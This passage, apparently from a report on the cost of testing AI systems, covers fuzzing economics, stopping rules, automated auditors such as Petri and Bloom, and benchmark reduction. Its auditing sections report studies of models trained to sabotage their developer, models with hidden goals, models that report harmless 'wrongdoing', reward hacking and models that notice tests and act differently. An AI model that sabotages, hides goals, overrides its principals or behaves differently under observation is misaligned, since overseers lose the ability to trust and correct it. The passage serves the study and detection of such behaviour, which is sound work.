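The model assumes that an input that fails once always fails. AI agents are less consistent, so a single pass doesn't show that a group is free of failures. If the agent fails 20% of the time in some situation, a tester needs 14 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The extra rollouts make each group much more expensive to test, but the tester pays for the analysis only once. With $1 of analysis and 14 rollouts at $2 each, the average cost per rollout is $2.07, and *c* per rollout falls to 1.04.

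Even ordinary software can behave this way. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for flaws in the core of Windows. They replayed each reported crash four times because some crashes are intermittent.

The model also assumes that the systematic tester can recognise the groups and test each exactly once, which no real method can do. Böhme and Paul note that even tests that exercise every branch and path of a program can miss errors. An AI agent may behave differently on two requests that look alike to the tester, or fail in the same way on two that look different. If only half the directed tests reach a new group, a cost of 1.5 per test becomes 3 per new group, above the break-even cost of 2.6 for 90% of equal groups.

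Analysis may also cost more over time, because the easy groups come first. Böhme and Paul point out that if analysis costs more for larger programs, there is always some program large enough for random testing to be cheaper. This objection is weaker for AI agents, because longer tasks also make rollouts more expensive.

### Starting with random tests and switching

Random tests are most productive at the start of a campaign, when almost every group is new. Böhme and Paul therefore propose a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones when the expected cost of reaching the next new group by chance exceeds *c*.

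With *k* equal groups, the tester switches from random to systematic tests after reaching *k*(1 − 1/*c*) of them. If there are 1,000 groups and *c* is 2, the switch comes after 500. Reaching those takes about 693 random tests at one unit each, and covering the other 500 with systematic tests costs 1,000 units, for a total of about 1,693. Systematic testing alone would cost 2,000 units, and random testing alone about 7,500. In the simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better.

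A tester can compare the methods by their cost per new kind of failure. In the earlier example with 2,000 random conversations, the next one had a 0.3% chance of revealing a new kind. At $2 per test, the next new kind would cost about $670. If 200 directed tests at $3 each then reveal four new kinds, each one costs $150, and the team should switch to directed tests. Repeating the comparison after every batch is a simple form of adaptive allocation. The results of the random phase can still be used to estimate the failure rate.

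### Why each further failure costs more

Both methods eventually have diminishing returns. The best evidence comes from *fuzzing*, which is feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. Both fuzzers generate inputs randomly, but keep those that reach new code and build new inputs from them.

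With 512 times as many machines, the time needed to find one set of known vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to less than a minute. But finding more vulnerabilities in the same amount of time required exponentially more machines, because each additional vulnerability multiplied the number needed by a roughly constant factor.

Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of machines by taking records from single machines and compressing the timestamps, as if the fuzzer had worked faster. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly. In a small experiment with 32 fuzzers that didn't share discoveries, the extra machines achieved much less.

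The explanation is that some bugs are far rarer than others. If bug *i* appears in a share *pᵢ* of tests, the expected number of bugs found after *n* tests is

$$U(n) = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

A bug usually appears once the number of random tests, *n*, reaches about 1/*pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the chance that a single test triggers that bug. Suppose an AI agent has two kinds of failure that each occur in one conversation out of 10, two that each occur in one out of 100, and so on. Each tenfold increase in testing then reveals about two more kinds.

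| Random tests | Cost at $2 each | Kinds of failure found | Cost per additional kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | 3.5 | |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | 5.5 | $900 |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | 7.5 | $9,000 |
| 100,000 | $200,000 | 9.5 | $90,000 |

If only one bug is left, however, or all the remaining ones are equally rare, doubling the number of tests roughly doubles the chance of finding a given bug until that chance gets high.

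*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes an AI system that found 36 of 40 known flaws from a past security competition for $1,785.60, or about $50 each. Someone planning a budget can't reliably use that price to estimate the cost of finding the next unknown flaw in a well-tested product.

### Defending against a richer attacker

Diminishing returns affect attackers as well. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding bugs, and that running them on 2.5 million machines for a month reveals five more. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker using the same fuzzers would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

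This is less reassuring than it sounds, because one bug may be enough for an attacker. Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, would have at most a 15% chance of finding a bug. That looks too low, because five bugs for every hundredfold increase works out at 0.75 bugs per doubling, which gives the attacker a roughly even chance.

The attacker may also use a different fuzzer. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, a 2015 post by the data scientist Eugene Bobukh, argues that how easy a bug is to find depends more on the fuzzer than on the product. Even after a sophisticated fuzzer has run millions of tests, someone with five lines of new code may still find many good bugs. Bobukh therefore expects twelve different fuzzers running for a month to find more bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. Security researchers who commented on Böhme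 and Falk's results similarly said that a better fuzzer can cut the cost of finding a bug by orders of magnitude, while extra machines cannot.

### Whether a better generator escapes the curve

AI models that read code are a new kind of test generator. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, used Anthropic's model to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model first ranked each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Agents then searched the most promising files first, each focusing on a different file so that they wouldn't keep finding the same bug.

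A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. If there were 36 findings, the average cost was less than $560 each. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues stress that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

They also spent about $10,000 on FFmpeg, a video library that people have fuzzed for years, and found several flaws, one of them 16 years old. Triggering that flaw takes a video frame with 65,536 slices, while ordinary video uses a handful. A fuzzer that makes random changes to ordinary videos would almost never produce such a frame, but a model can work out from the code that this number causes trouble, so its tests have a reasonable chance of triggering the flaw.

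Such a generator can therefore find more flaws after a search seemed complete. The older Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mythos later found 271, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The comparison is rough because the two searches may have differed in effort. Mozilla argues that cheap discovery helps defenders in the long run, since attackers benefit when flaws take months of human work to find. This depends on developers fixing the flaws quickly, and when Carlini and colleagues wrote, developers had fully patched less than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos had found.

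Kim, Lee and colleagues measured whether returns diminish within a single search, which these totals don't show. They tested seven models on 12 parts of Windows, with a budget of three million output tokens per search. GPT-6 Sol found 22 new bugs with its second million tokens and 43 with its third, so its returns were still increasing. Grok 4.7 found only one more bug with its last million, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found only two. Sol may have needed the early tokens to analyze the programs. Only a longer search would show when its returns start to fall.

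*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested models on flaws in the rules an application enforces, such as who may see which data, and found that extra spending helped little. In an experiment with larger budgets, 8 of 160 attempts succeeded, and 5 of those finished within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved.

A better generator seems to find more flaws for the same money, but there is no good evidence that its returns never diminish. The searches by Kim, Lee and colleagues cost $53,500 in tokens and found 146 previously unknown flaws, or about $370 each. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) cites an OpenAI run that found 948 flaws in Linux for about $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. These are averages, and someone deciding whether to continue needs to know what the next flaw will cost, which may be far more.

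### When further testing stops paying

Bobukh's post also includes a cost model for deciding when to stop. If each test costs *X*, the total cost of running *N* tests and then stopping is

$$C + XN + Y\,U(N) + q\,T\,\bigl(B - U(N)\bigr)$$

*C* is the setup cost, *U*(*N*) the number of bugs found and *Y* the cost of handling each one, including the fix. *B* is the total number of bugs in the product. Each bug that testing misses has a probability *q* of coming to light or being exploited later, which would cost *T*. If finding the next bug takes Δ*N* tests, testing pays as long as

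$$X\,\Delta N + Y < q\,T$$

The tester should stop when finding and handling the next bug would cost more than the expected loss from leaving it in.

Suppose a test of the airline agent costs $2, handling a failure costs $500, and a missed failure has a 25% chance of causing $40,000 of damage. The expected loss from a missed failure is $10,000, so after subtracting the handling cost, the team can spend up to $9,500, or 4,750 tests, to find the next kind of failure. After the 2,000 conversations in the earlier example, finding the next new kind should take about 330 tests, so the team should continue. If only four kinds have occurred exactly once after 20,000 tests, finding the next new kind should take about 5,000 tests, and the team should stop.

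If the team hasn't found anything yet, it can use the same limit. It tests until it has spent $9,500, resetting the total to zero each time it finds a serious failure.

Cheaper tests don't necessarily justify a smaller budget. In the table above, the team finds two new kinds of failure with each tenfold increase in tests, so finding the next kind at the current rate always costs about 1.15 times what the team has already spent on tests. The team should therefore stop after spending about $8,250, whatever a test costs. If the price fell from $2 to $1 per test, the team could run twice as many tests for the same money, but would find only about 0.6 more kinds of failure.

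### What the stopping rule can miss

Bobukh treats *q* as constant, but rare failures often do less damage. Suppose the airline handles a million conversations a year and each mistake costs $50. A failure that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations costs $5,000 a year, and one that is ten times rarer costs $500. The rarer failure is also harder to find, so the team has two reasons to stop sooner. This reasoning doesn't apply if someone is deliberately looking for the failure. Bobukh says that, as a security specialist, he would push for setting *q* to 100%.

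How long an attacker keeps searching depends on what a flaw is worth to them. State-sponsored groups may go on long after further searching stops being worth the cost to a company. Bobukh concludes that companies should still fuzz, mainly to make it more expensive for new attackers to start.

The cost of handling failures, *Y*, matters more as tests get cheaper. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that it is easy to have a model report a supposed problem but slow and expensive to deal with the report. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is moving from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. If checking a report costs $200 and only one in five is real, each real flaw costs $1,000 before anyone starts to fix it. When *Y* exceeds *qT*, looking for more flaws doesn't pay even if the tests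 are free.

The rule can also stop a search too early, because past results don't reveal a cluster of much rarer bugs. Böhme and Falk saw this when they ran a fuzzer on the LibXML2 library for three months. Progress followed one line for a while and then moved to a steeper one. In an older case from Microsoft's post, 27 million tests with one fuzzer didn't flatten the curve. Bobukh concludes that nobody can predict such a curve far ahead. A team that reaches its stopping point should therefore consider briefly trying a different generator before it ends the search.

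## Using agents to generate tests

A *test agent* is a program that acts inside a test and adapts to the system under test to provoke a chosen behaviour. For example, a simulated airline customer is a test agent if it keeps changing its story until the booking agent breaks the airline's policy. As with other directed tests, whether a test agent is worth the extra cost depends on how much an ordinary test costs.

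### Simulated pedestrians

Chance and colleagues measured this tradeoff with a simulated car that drives at about 20 mph along a straight road 99 metres long, with pedestrians on the pavements. They wanted to test whether the car avoids a pedestrian who steps into its path while it still has time to react. The car needs 12 metres to stop. If someone steps out closer than that, a collision is unavoidable and testers learn little about the car's decisions. A test is useful when someone steps into the 9 metres just beyond that distance. The car covers 9 metres in each one-second step of the simulation, called a tick, so the pedestrian's timing has to be good.

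Chance and colleagues ran four kinds of pedestrian behaviour 1,000 times each, from the same random starting positions. The table shows their results with three pedestrians. An attempt succeeds if a pedestrian enters the useful zone.

| Behaviour | What the pedestrians do | Success rate | Lines of code | CPU time | Ticks to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Stand still or move in any direction | 42.7% | 23 | 0.09 s | 9.11 |
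| Constrained random | Walk along the pavement, cross at a random moment | 56.0% | 82 | 0.08 s | 8.83 |
| Proximity | Walk along the pavement, cross when the car is near | 85.5% | 86 | 0.37 s | 6.79 |
| Election | As above, but only the nearest pedestrian crosses | 71.7% | 235 | 0.49 s | 6.59 |

The proximity pedestrians succeeded twice as often as the random ones but used four times as much processor time. To see which are cheaper, we also have to count the ticks that failed attempts use up. The road is 11 ticks long, so if a failed attempt lasts until the car reaches the end, an average success takes

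$$t + 11\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

ticks, where *s* is the success rate and *t* is the length of a successful attempt. This gives 23.9 ticks for random pedestrians and 8.7 for proximity pedestrians, a saving of about 15 ticks per success.

If the CPU times in the table are per success, the proximity pedestrians use an extra 0.28 seconds to save those 15 ticks, so they take less total computing time when simulating one tick takes more than about 18 milliseconds. If the CPU times are per attempt, this break-even point is about 15 milliseconds. Compared with the constrained random pedestrians, it is about 33 milliseconds whether the times are per success or per attempt.

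In a detailed driving simulator that runs in real time, each tick takes a second, and a success would take about 24 seconds with random pedestrians and 9 seconds with proximity pedestrians. In a crude simulator where each tick takes only a millisecond, a success with random pedestrians would take a third to a half as long as one with proximity pedestrians.

Programming costs can matter more than either. If the 63 extra lines of code cost $400 to write and the real-time simulator costs $1 an hour, the code saves about $0.004 per success and recovers its cost only after about 96,000 successes. With a simulator that costs $20 an hour, it does so after about 4,800 successes.

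More elaborate agents aren't necessarily better. The election pedestrians needed almost three times as much code as the proximity ones, used more processor time and succeeded less often. They are more realistic, though, since three people rarely step in front of the same car at once. Adding pedestrians narrows the gap in success rates between random and directed behaviour. With 20 pedestrians, the rates are nearly equal, but the random ones spend much of their time standing in the road.

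The experiment covered only one road and one rule, and the car was easy to intercept because it never braked or turned. Chance and colleagues counted a test as successful if the situation arose, and did not examine how the car responded. If a real driving system failed in one out of 1,000 such situations, finding a failure in the real-time simulator would take about 6.7 hours with random pedestrians and 2.5 hours with proximity pedestrians. This assumes that the system is equally likely to fail in both kinds of test, which the experiment can't show.

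### Petri

For chatbots and AI agents, the test agent is often another language model. Petri, a tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and later handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, works this way. Its documentation calls the test agent an "auditor" and each conversation an "audit", although an audit of a developer covers far more than one conversation.

A test starts with a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation. The example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* tells the test agent to play someone near the start of a manic episode who doesn't realise it, and to see whether the system under test will support irrational or destructive plans. The test agent makes a plan, invents the user and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It then sends a message, reads the reply and decides what to do next.

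If the system under test uses a tool, for example to search a database, the test agent makes up the result. If the system refuses, the test agent can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. By default, the test agent has up to 30 turns. Another model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy. The judge also cites the messages that support each score, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

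Petri's test agent improvises the kind of database, tools and policy that τ-bench needed in advance. This removes most of the fixed modelling cost, but the tester pays for the improvisation in every conversation. The tester also has to rely on a model judge, because there is no real database for a short program to check at the end.

People still decide what to test. Anthropic estimates that trying out a new hypothesis takes only minutes of hands-on work, but a good set of seeds takes longer. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the developers spend most of their time listing possible behaviours and situations. They then draft seeds, remove redundant or unclear ones and try the rest on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily. If the test agent doesn't act as intended, they reword the seed. People also have to read the transcripts that the judge rates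 most concerning.

With Petri, researchers can vary a scenario with little work. In one experiment, Anthropic placed models in fictional companies, hid evidence of wrongdoing among the companies' documents, and then changed one factor at a time. Models tried to report the wrongdoing more often when they had more freedom to act, when the company's leaders were complicit, and when the wrongdoing was more serious. Some tried to report it even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Without a test agent, someone would have had to write new emails and documents for each variation.

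### Bloom

Petri explores many kinds of misbehaviour, while its companion tool Bloom measures how often one kind occurs across many scenarios. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and writes a detailed account of what to measure.
2. A model invents scenarios, including the user, the system prompt and the setting.
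3. A test agent plays out the scenarios, simulating the user and any tools, until it elicits the behaviour or runs out of turns.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Bloom's test agent can't go back and try a different approach, because repeated attempts would inflate this rate, just as pass@*k* rises with more attempts.

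The researcher mainly generates a few sample conversations, checks whether they test the intended behaviour, and adjusts the settings and prompts until they do. Anthropic says that four evaluations built with Bloom took only a few days to design, refine and generate. Each had 100 conversations, repeated three times for each of 16 models, so the four required 19,200 conversations in total. At an assumed $1 each, these would cost $19,200, whereas a week of a researcher's time costs $5,500 to $9,700 at METR's advertised salaries. When a tool generates the tests, running them may therefore cost more than the researcher's time.

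### What test agents find and miss

One way to evaluate a test agent is to give a model a known flaw and see whether the agent finds it. In 2025, Anthropic did this with three agents. One, a red-teaming agent similar to Petri, held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. Another wrote evaluations for behaviours that researchers specified, and 88% of its evaluations distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

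The third agent investigated a model with a hidden goal. Working alone under realistic conditions, it identified the goal in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many copies and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42% but took much more compute. These results may not apply to real flaws, which could be harder to find than implanted ones. Anthropic had also used the hidden-goal model while developing the agent, which may have inflated the result.

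In a similar experiment, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give models ten different quirks, and Bloom clearly separated nine of the altered models from the originals. The tenth quirk was self-promotion, and the original model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

A low score can mean the test agent was weak. For one quirk, the altered model and the original scored only about one point apart when GPT-5 was the test agent, but about six points apart with other test agents. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* calls a weak test agent the most common cause of disappointing results.

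Even when the test agent finds a problem, the summary may omit it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. They ran Petri on each model as Anthropic does before a release, producing about 2,100 transcripts from 700 seeds. The automated reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

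The judge had almost always recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence got lost when thousands of results were combined into averages and summaries. The harmless models also misbehaved unusually often, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide from tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether this method would catch one that had.

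### What an automated conversation costs

Meridian Labs says a run of Petri's full default set takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend", but gives no figure. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) compared Petri with their own tool, SimpleAudit. A Petri run used about 717,000 tokens, of which the test agent used 467,000, the judge 139,000 and the system under test 111,000. SimpleAudit, whose test agent sends messages but doesn't simulate tools, used about 422,000.

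If a fixed script replaced Petri's test agent and the rest of the run used the same number of tokens, the run would use 250,000 tokens. Petri uses 2.9 times as many, so if all tokens cost the same, it must find failures more than 2.9 times as often as the script to be cheaper per failure. This may be easy for rare failures. A test agent that provoked GPT-5.4's pretended web searches in 1% of its conversations would find them about 28 times as often as they occur in real replies.

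The cost in dollars depends on the models and the length of the conversation. The estimate below uses the prices for Claude Opus 4.7 in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026): $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with stored text costing $6.25 per million tokens to save and $0.50 to reread. It assumes that:

- all three models charge these prices;
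- each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, which both the test agent and the system under test reread every time;
- per turn, the test agent writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and the system under test writes 500;
- the judge reads the conversation and 10,000 tokens of instructions, and writes 5,000 tokens.

A 30-turn conversation then takes 970,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. It costs about $6.10, or $2.26 if the models reuse stored text.

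| Set of tests | Conversations | Cost with stored text | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri 2.0's default seeds, once | 181 | $410 | $1,100 |
| Anthropic's pre-release testing of one model | 2,100 | $4,700 | $12,800 |

The actual cost could be considerably higher, because the test agent also rereads its plans and may try several versions of a conversation. It could also be lower, because many conversations end early and testers can use cheaper models. *AuditBench* (2026) used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the test agent and ran about 318 conversations per model, each with at most 15 turns. In the estimate above, halving the turns to 15 would cut the cost of a conversation from $6.10 to about $2.00, or from $2.26 to $1.10 with stored text.

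Human review is cheap compared with running the tests. Testing all five models in the sabotage experiment would have cost about $24,000 with stored text. Two hours of a researcher's time, which costs less than $500 at METR's salaries, raised the number of saboteurs caught from one to three.

### Making the tests more realistic

Systems that notice a test may behave differently. Language models acting as test agents often reveal the test through implausible users, inconsistent tool results or obvious *honeypots* (planted opportunities to misbehave). Petri 2.0 added a model that checks each of the test agent's actions and returns unrealistic ones for rewriting. Together with better seeds, this led to a median 47% reduction in signs that Claude models had noticed the test. But the check also made some honeypots so inconspicuous that models missed them, so those conversations no longer tested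 the intended behaviour.

A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. Researchers therefore show a model one test transcript and one real transcript and ask which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is how often it picks the test transcript, so a rate of 50% would mean it can't tell them apart.

Making tests realistic can add a one-time cost or a cost to every test. Real system prompts, tool definitions and code are mostly a one-time cost. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave these to the test agent, which raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for reward hacking. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, so the less realistic tests probably weren't misleading in this case.

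The other approach uses more compute on each message. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the test agent drafts four versions of its next action. A copy of the system under test criticises each version, the test agent revises it, and the copy picks the more realistic of the old and new versions. After two rounds of this, the four winners compete in a knockout. The method takes about 31 model calls per turn, compared with one for ordinary Petri. It raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, so both models could still usually spot the test.

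Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried spending the money on longer tests, with 235 turns instead of 30. These produced more concerning behaviour than the more realistic tests and cost 59% to 81% as much. The longer tests are better for finding as many problems as possible, since current models rarely seem to behave well just because they have noticed a test. The realistic tests are better for someone who needs to trust a good result.

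Unrealistic tests can both hide problems and exaggerate them. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when the test agent made them openly, but complied more often when they were part of routine work. GPT-5.5 looked safer in the realistic tests, because much of its bad behaviour in the less realistic ones was a response to extreme situations, such as clear evidence of wrongdoing with nobody inside the company to report it to.

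Some of the extra money is wasted because the more realistic conversations tend to drift from the seed. For GPT-5.5, a score for how well the conversation followed the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest refining only the most important turns to save money, but they haven't tested this.

### False alarms

An agent that searches widely produces a lot for people to read. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found its seven behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, and people then had to sort through most of them. In the sabotage experiment, even the harmless models did some suspicious things that a real investigation would have had to follow up. One, for example, wrote a misleading report while monitoring another system.

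Even a fairly accurate judge raises mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose 1% of 2,100 conversations contain a real problem, and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags about 19 conversations with real problems and 104 harmless ones. If each flagged conversation takes ten minutes to check and the reviewer earns $150 an hour, the review costs about $3,100. Adding the estimated $4,700 for the conversations makes the total about $410 per confirmed problem, and several of the 19 may show the same problem.

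Using a small model as the judge can save money but miss many serious cases. Gautam and colleagues found that a judge with 4 billion parameters gave a low severity rating or a pass to 44% of the cases that a much stronger judge rated serious. Judges with 35 billion parameters or more missed about 10%.

The test agent can cause some alarms itself by getting stuck in a loop or failing to follow the seed. The resulting score is weak evidence about the system under test. Petri's judge scores these problems separately, and Meridian Labs recommends checking those scores first, then discarding or rerunning the affected conversations.

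### Why the findings don't give a failure rate

As with other directed tests, the results don't show how often users will encounter a failure. The failure rate in use is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{failure}\mid s)$$

where *P*(*s*) is how often situation *s* occurs, which a test agent's results can't reveal. Suppose Bloom elicits a behaviour in 10% of conversations about a certain situation. If the situation occurs in one real conversation out of 10,000, it leads to one failure per 100,000 conversations. If it occurs in one out of 100, it leads to one failure per 1,000. Even the 10% may be too high, because a test agent may push harder than real users do.

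The same applies to Petri's scores. Anthropic notes that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Bloom's rates depend on which model invents the scenarios. When Gupta and colleagues used models to generate questions about politics, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried.

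Comparisons between models are more informative, as long as the seeds, test agent and judge stay the same, but they still require repeated runs. With SimpleAudit, a safe model's score from one run typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100. The average of nine runs was typically within 0.9 points of that average. At an average price of $7 per million tokens, ten Petri runs of 717,000 tokens each would cost about $50 per model.

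The strongest test agent isn't always the best one for comparing models. When Gautam and colleagues used a frontier model as the test agent, it lowered all the safe models' scores so much that the differences between them almost disappeared. A tester looking for failures should probably pay for a strong agent, but a weaker, cheaper agent may give a clearer answer to a tester choosing between models.

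## Dividing a fixed budget among tests

A team's budget rarely covers every test it could run, however it generates them. The simplest way to save money is to drop tests whose results the team can predict. If every earlier model passed a question, a new model probably will too, so including that question adds little information.

### Shrinking a set of questions

*Item response theory* (IRT), the statistics behind exams such as the SAT, measures how much each question adds. It estimates an ability *θ* for each test-taker and a difficulty *b* for each question from past results. In the simplest version, the chance of a pass is

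$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

and the information the answer gives about ability is *p*(1 − *p*). A question that matches the model's ability has a 50% chance of a pass and gives 0.25 units of information. If ability exceeds difficulty by 4, the chance is 98% and the answer gives only 0.018 units, so 14 such questions tell the tester about as much as one well-matched question.

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used a version of IRT that models several abilities to shrink MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions. They took the published answers of 395 models and fitted IRT to the answers from three quarters of those models. Then they sorted the questions into 100 groups by the abilities they require and picked one question to represent each group. A new model answers only those 100, and the fitted equations predict the rest. The predicted scores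 were off by about two percentage points on average, and by no more than four for almost every model. They also cut a collection of six benchmarks from 29,000 questions to 180.

Someone who only wants a ranking can also test some models on fewer examples than others. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) studied HELM, a large Stanford benchmark that could cost more than $10,000 per model. The paper's procedure, Flash-HELM, first tests a model on a sample of 20 examples. If the model clearly ranks near the bottom, testing stops, because few people care whether it is 28th or 31st. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set. For seven new models, this gave nearly the same ranks as the full benchmark with up to 200 times less compute.

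Perlitz and colleagues advise dropping examples rather than whole subjects. HELM had far more examples than it needed to rank models, but only 16 subjects, and a different choice of subjects could easily have changed which model ranked first.

### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

The saving is much smaller for agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, which are the most informative. The table shows the typical saving per agent evaluation.

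| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Reduction | Saving per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 28 | 1.8 times | $10 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 2.0 times | $70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 2.4 times | $95 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 3.0 times | $44 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 3.2 times | $189 |

Hugging Face puts the possible reduction for agent benchmarks at 2 to 3.5 times, compared with 100 to 200 times for older benchmarks. One reason is that agent benchmarks start with dozens or hundreds of tasks rather than thousands. Their tasks also overlap less. The average correlation between agents' results on two tasks was between 0.03 and 0.30, so success on one task is a weak predictor of success on another. Results from a single run are also noisy.

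The filter still ranked agents well when its tasks were chosen using some scaffolds and the agents tested were built on another. With the best selection method for each benchmark, it put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. It was much worse at predicting the agents' actual scores, so it isn't reliable for a tester who needs to know whether an agent passes 80% of tasks, and not just whether it beats a rival.

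The filter also needs past results from five to ten agents on the full benchmark, or about fifteen for a stable choice of tasks, so it suits a leaderboard better than a firm testing one product. It doesn't work when few tasks are of medium difficulty. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, only four of 65 tasks qualified.

### Newer methods

Testers can reduce the number of tasks further by choosing each one based on the agent's earlier results. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) applied this method to 166 recorded runs of SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix 500 real software bugs. After each result, a program updated its estimate of the agent's ability and picked the unused task whose difficulty was closest to that estimate. After 25 tasks, the ability estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with those from all 500. The predicted success rates were off by 3.2 percentage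 points on average, compared with 7.0 for the plain success rate on 25 random tasks.

That is a twentyfold reduction, but 25 tasks may not be enough to choose between two good agents. The 166 runs had success rates from 0.4% to 79%, and agents that different are easy to put in roughly the right order. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, asked how many tasks it takes to reach the same conclusion as the full benchmark about which of two agents is better. With few errors allowed and at most a quarter of the comparisons left undecided, it took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, 25% on τ-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified.

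*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to choose a subset of tasks without using past results. On five of the ten benchmarks, the method that best estimated success rates sorted tasks into categories, such as which program a bug came from, and took tasks from each category in turn. For one agent on SWE-bench Verified, testing on 100 tasks chosen this way cost $47 instead of $225, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points. An estimate from 100 random tasks would typically be off by about three points, so the small error here may be partly luck.

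Selecting tasks with a language model was better at finding failures. Of the tasks the model picked as hardest after reading them, 53% ended in failure, compared with 27% of randomly chosen tasks.

Researchers disagree about how much selecting tests carefully improves on sampling them at random. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites evidence that simple random sampling is hard to beat, particularly for systems unlike those tested before. *BayesAME* (2026) argues that carefully chosen subsets do better when the tester has detailed scores from a varied set of earlier models. Few teams testing their own product have such scores, so a random sample spread across categories is probably their safest choice.

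Testers can also keep every task but stop rollouts early. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes stopping a rollout once its outcome can be predicted from reference answers and records of other agents.

### What a good ranking can hide

A subset of tasks can rank models almost perfectly and still miss their most dangerous failures. Suppose 98% of earlier agents refused to delete a customer's records without permission. The 30–70% filter drops this task because the task hardly helps rank agents. Failing it would lower a new agent's score on a 300-task benchmark by only a third of a percentage point, so even the ranking from the full benchmark would barely change.

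Random subsets can also miss flaws that few questions reveal. If only ten of MMLU's 14,000 questions could reveal a certain flaw, a random sample of 100 would have a 7% chance of including any of them.

Dropping the hardest tasks is risky too when the test is meant to detect dangerous abilities. A hacking task that no model has solved doesn't help rank existing models, but the first success on it may be a very important result. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) warns against using its subsets for models much better or worse than the models used to select them, because such models may get every question right or every question wrong. A team should therefore run its most important safety tests in full, even if they barely affect the ranking.

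### Adaptive allocation

*Adaptive allocation* means using the results so far to decide which test to run next. Bulut used it to measure ability. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used it to look for serious failures in 70 airline scenarios, 50 from τ-bench and 20 of their own.

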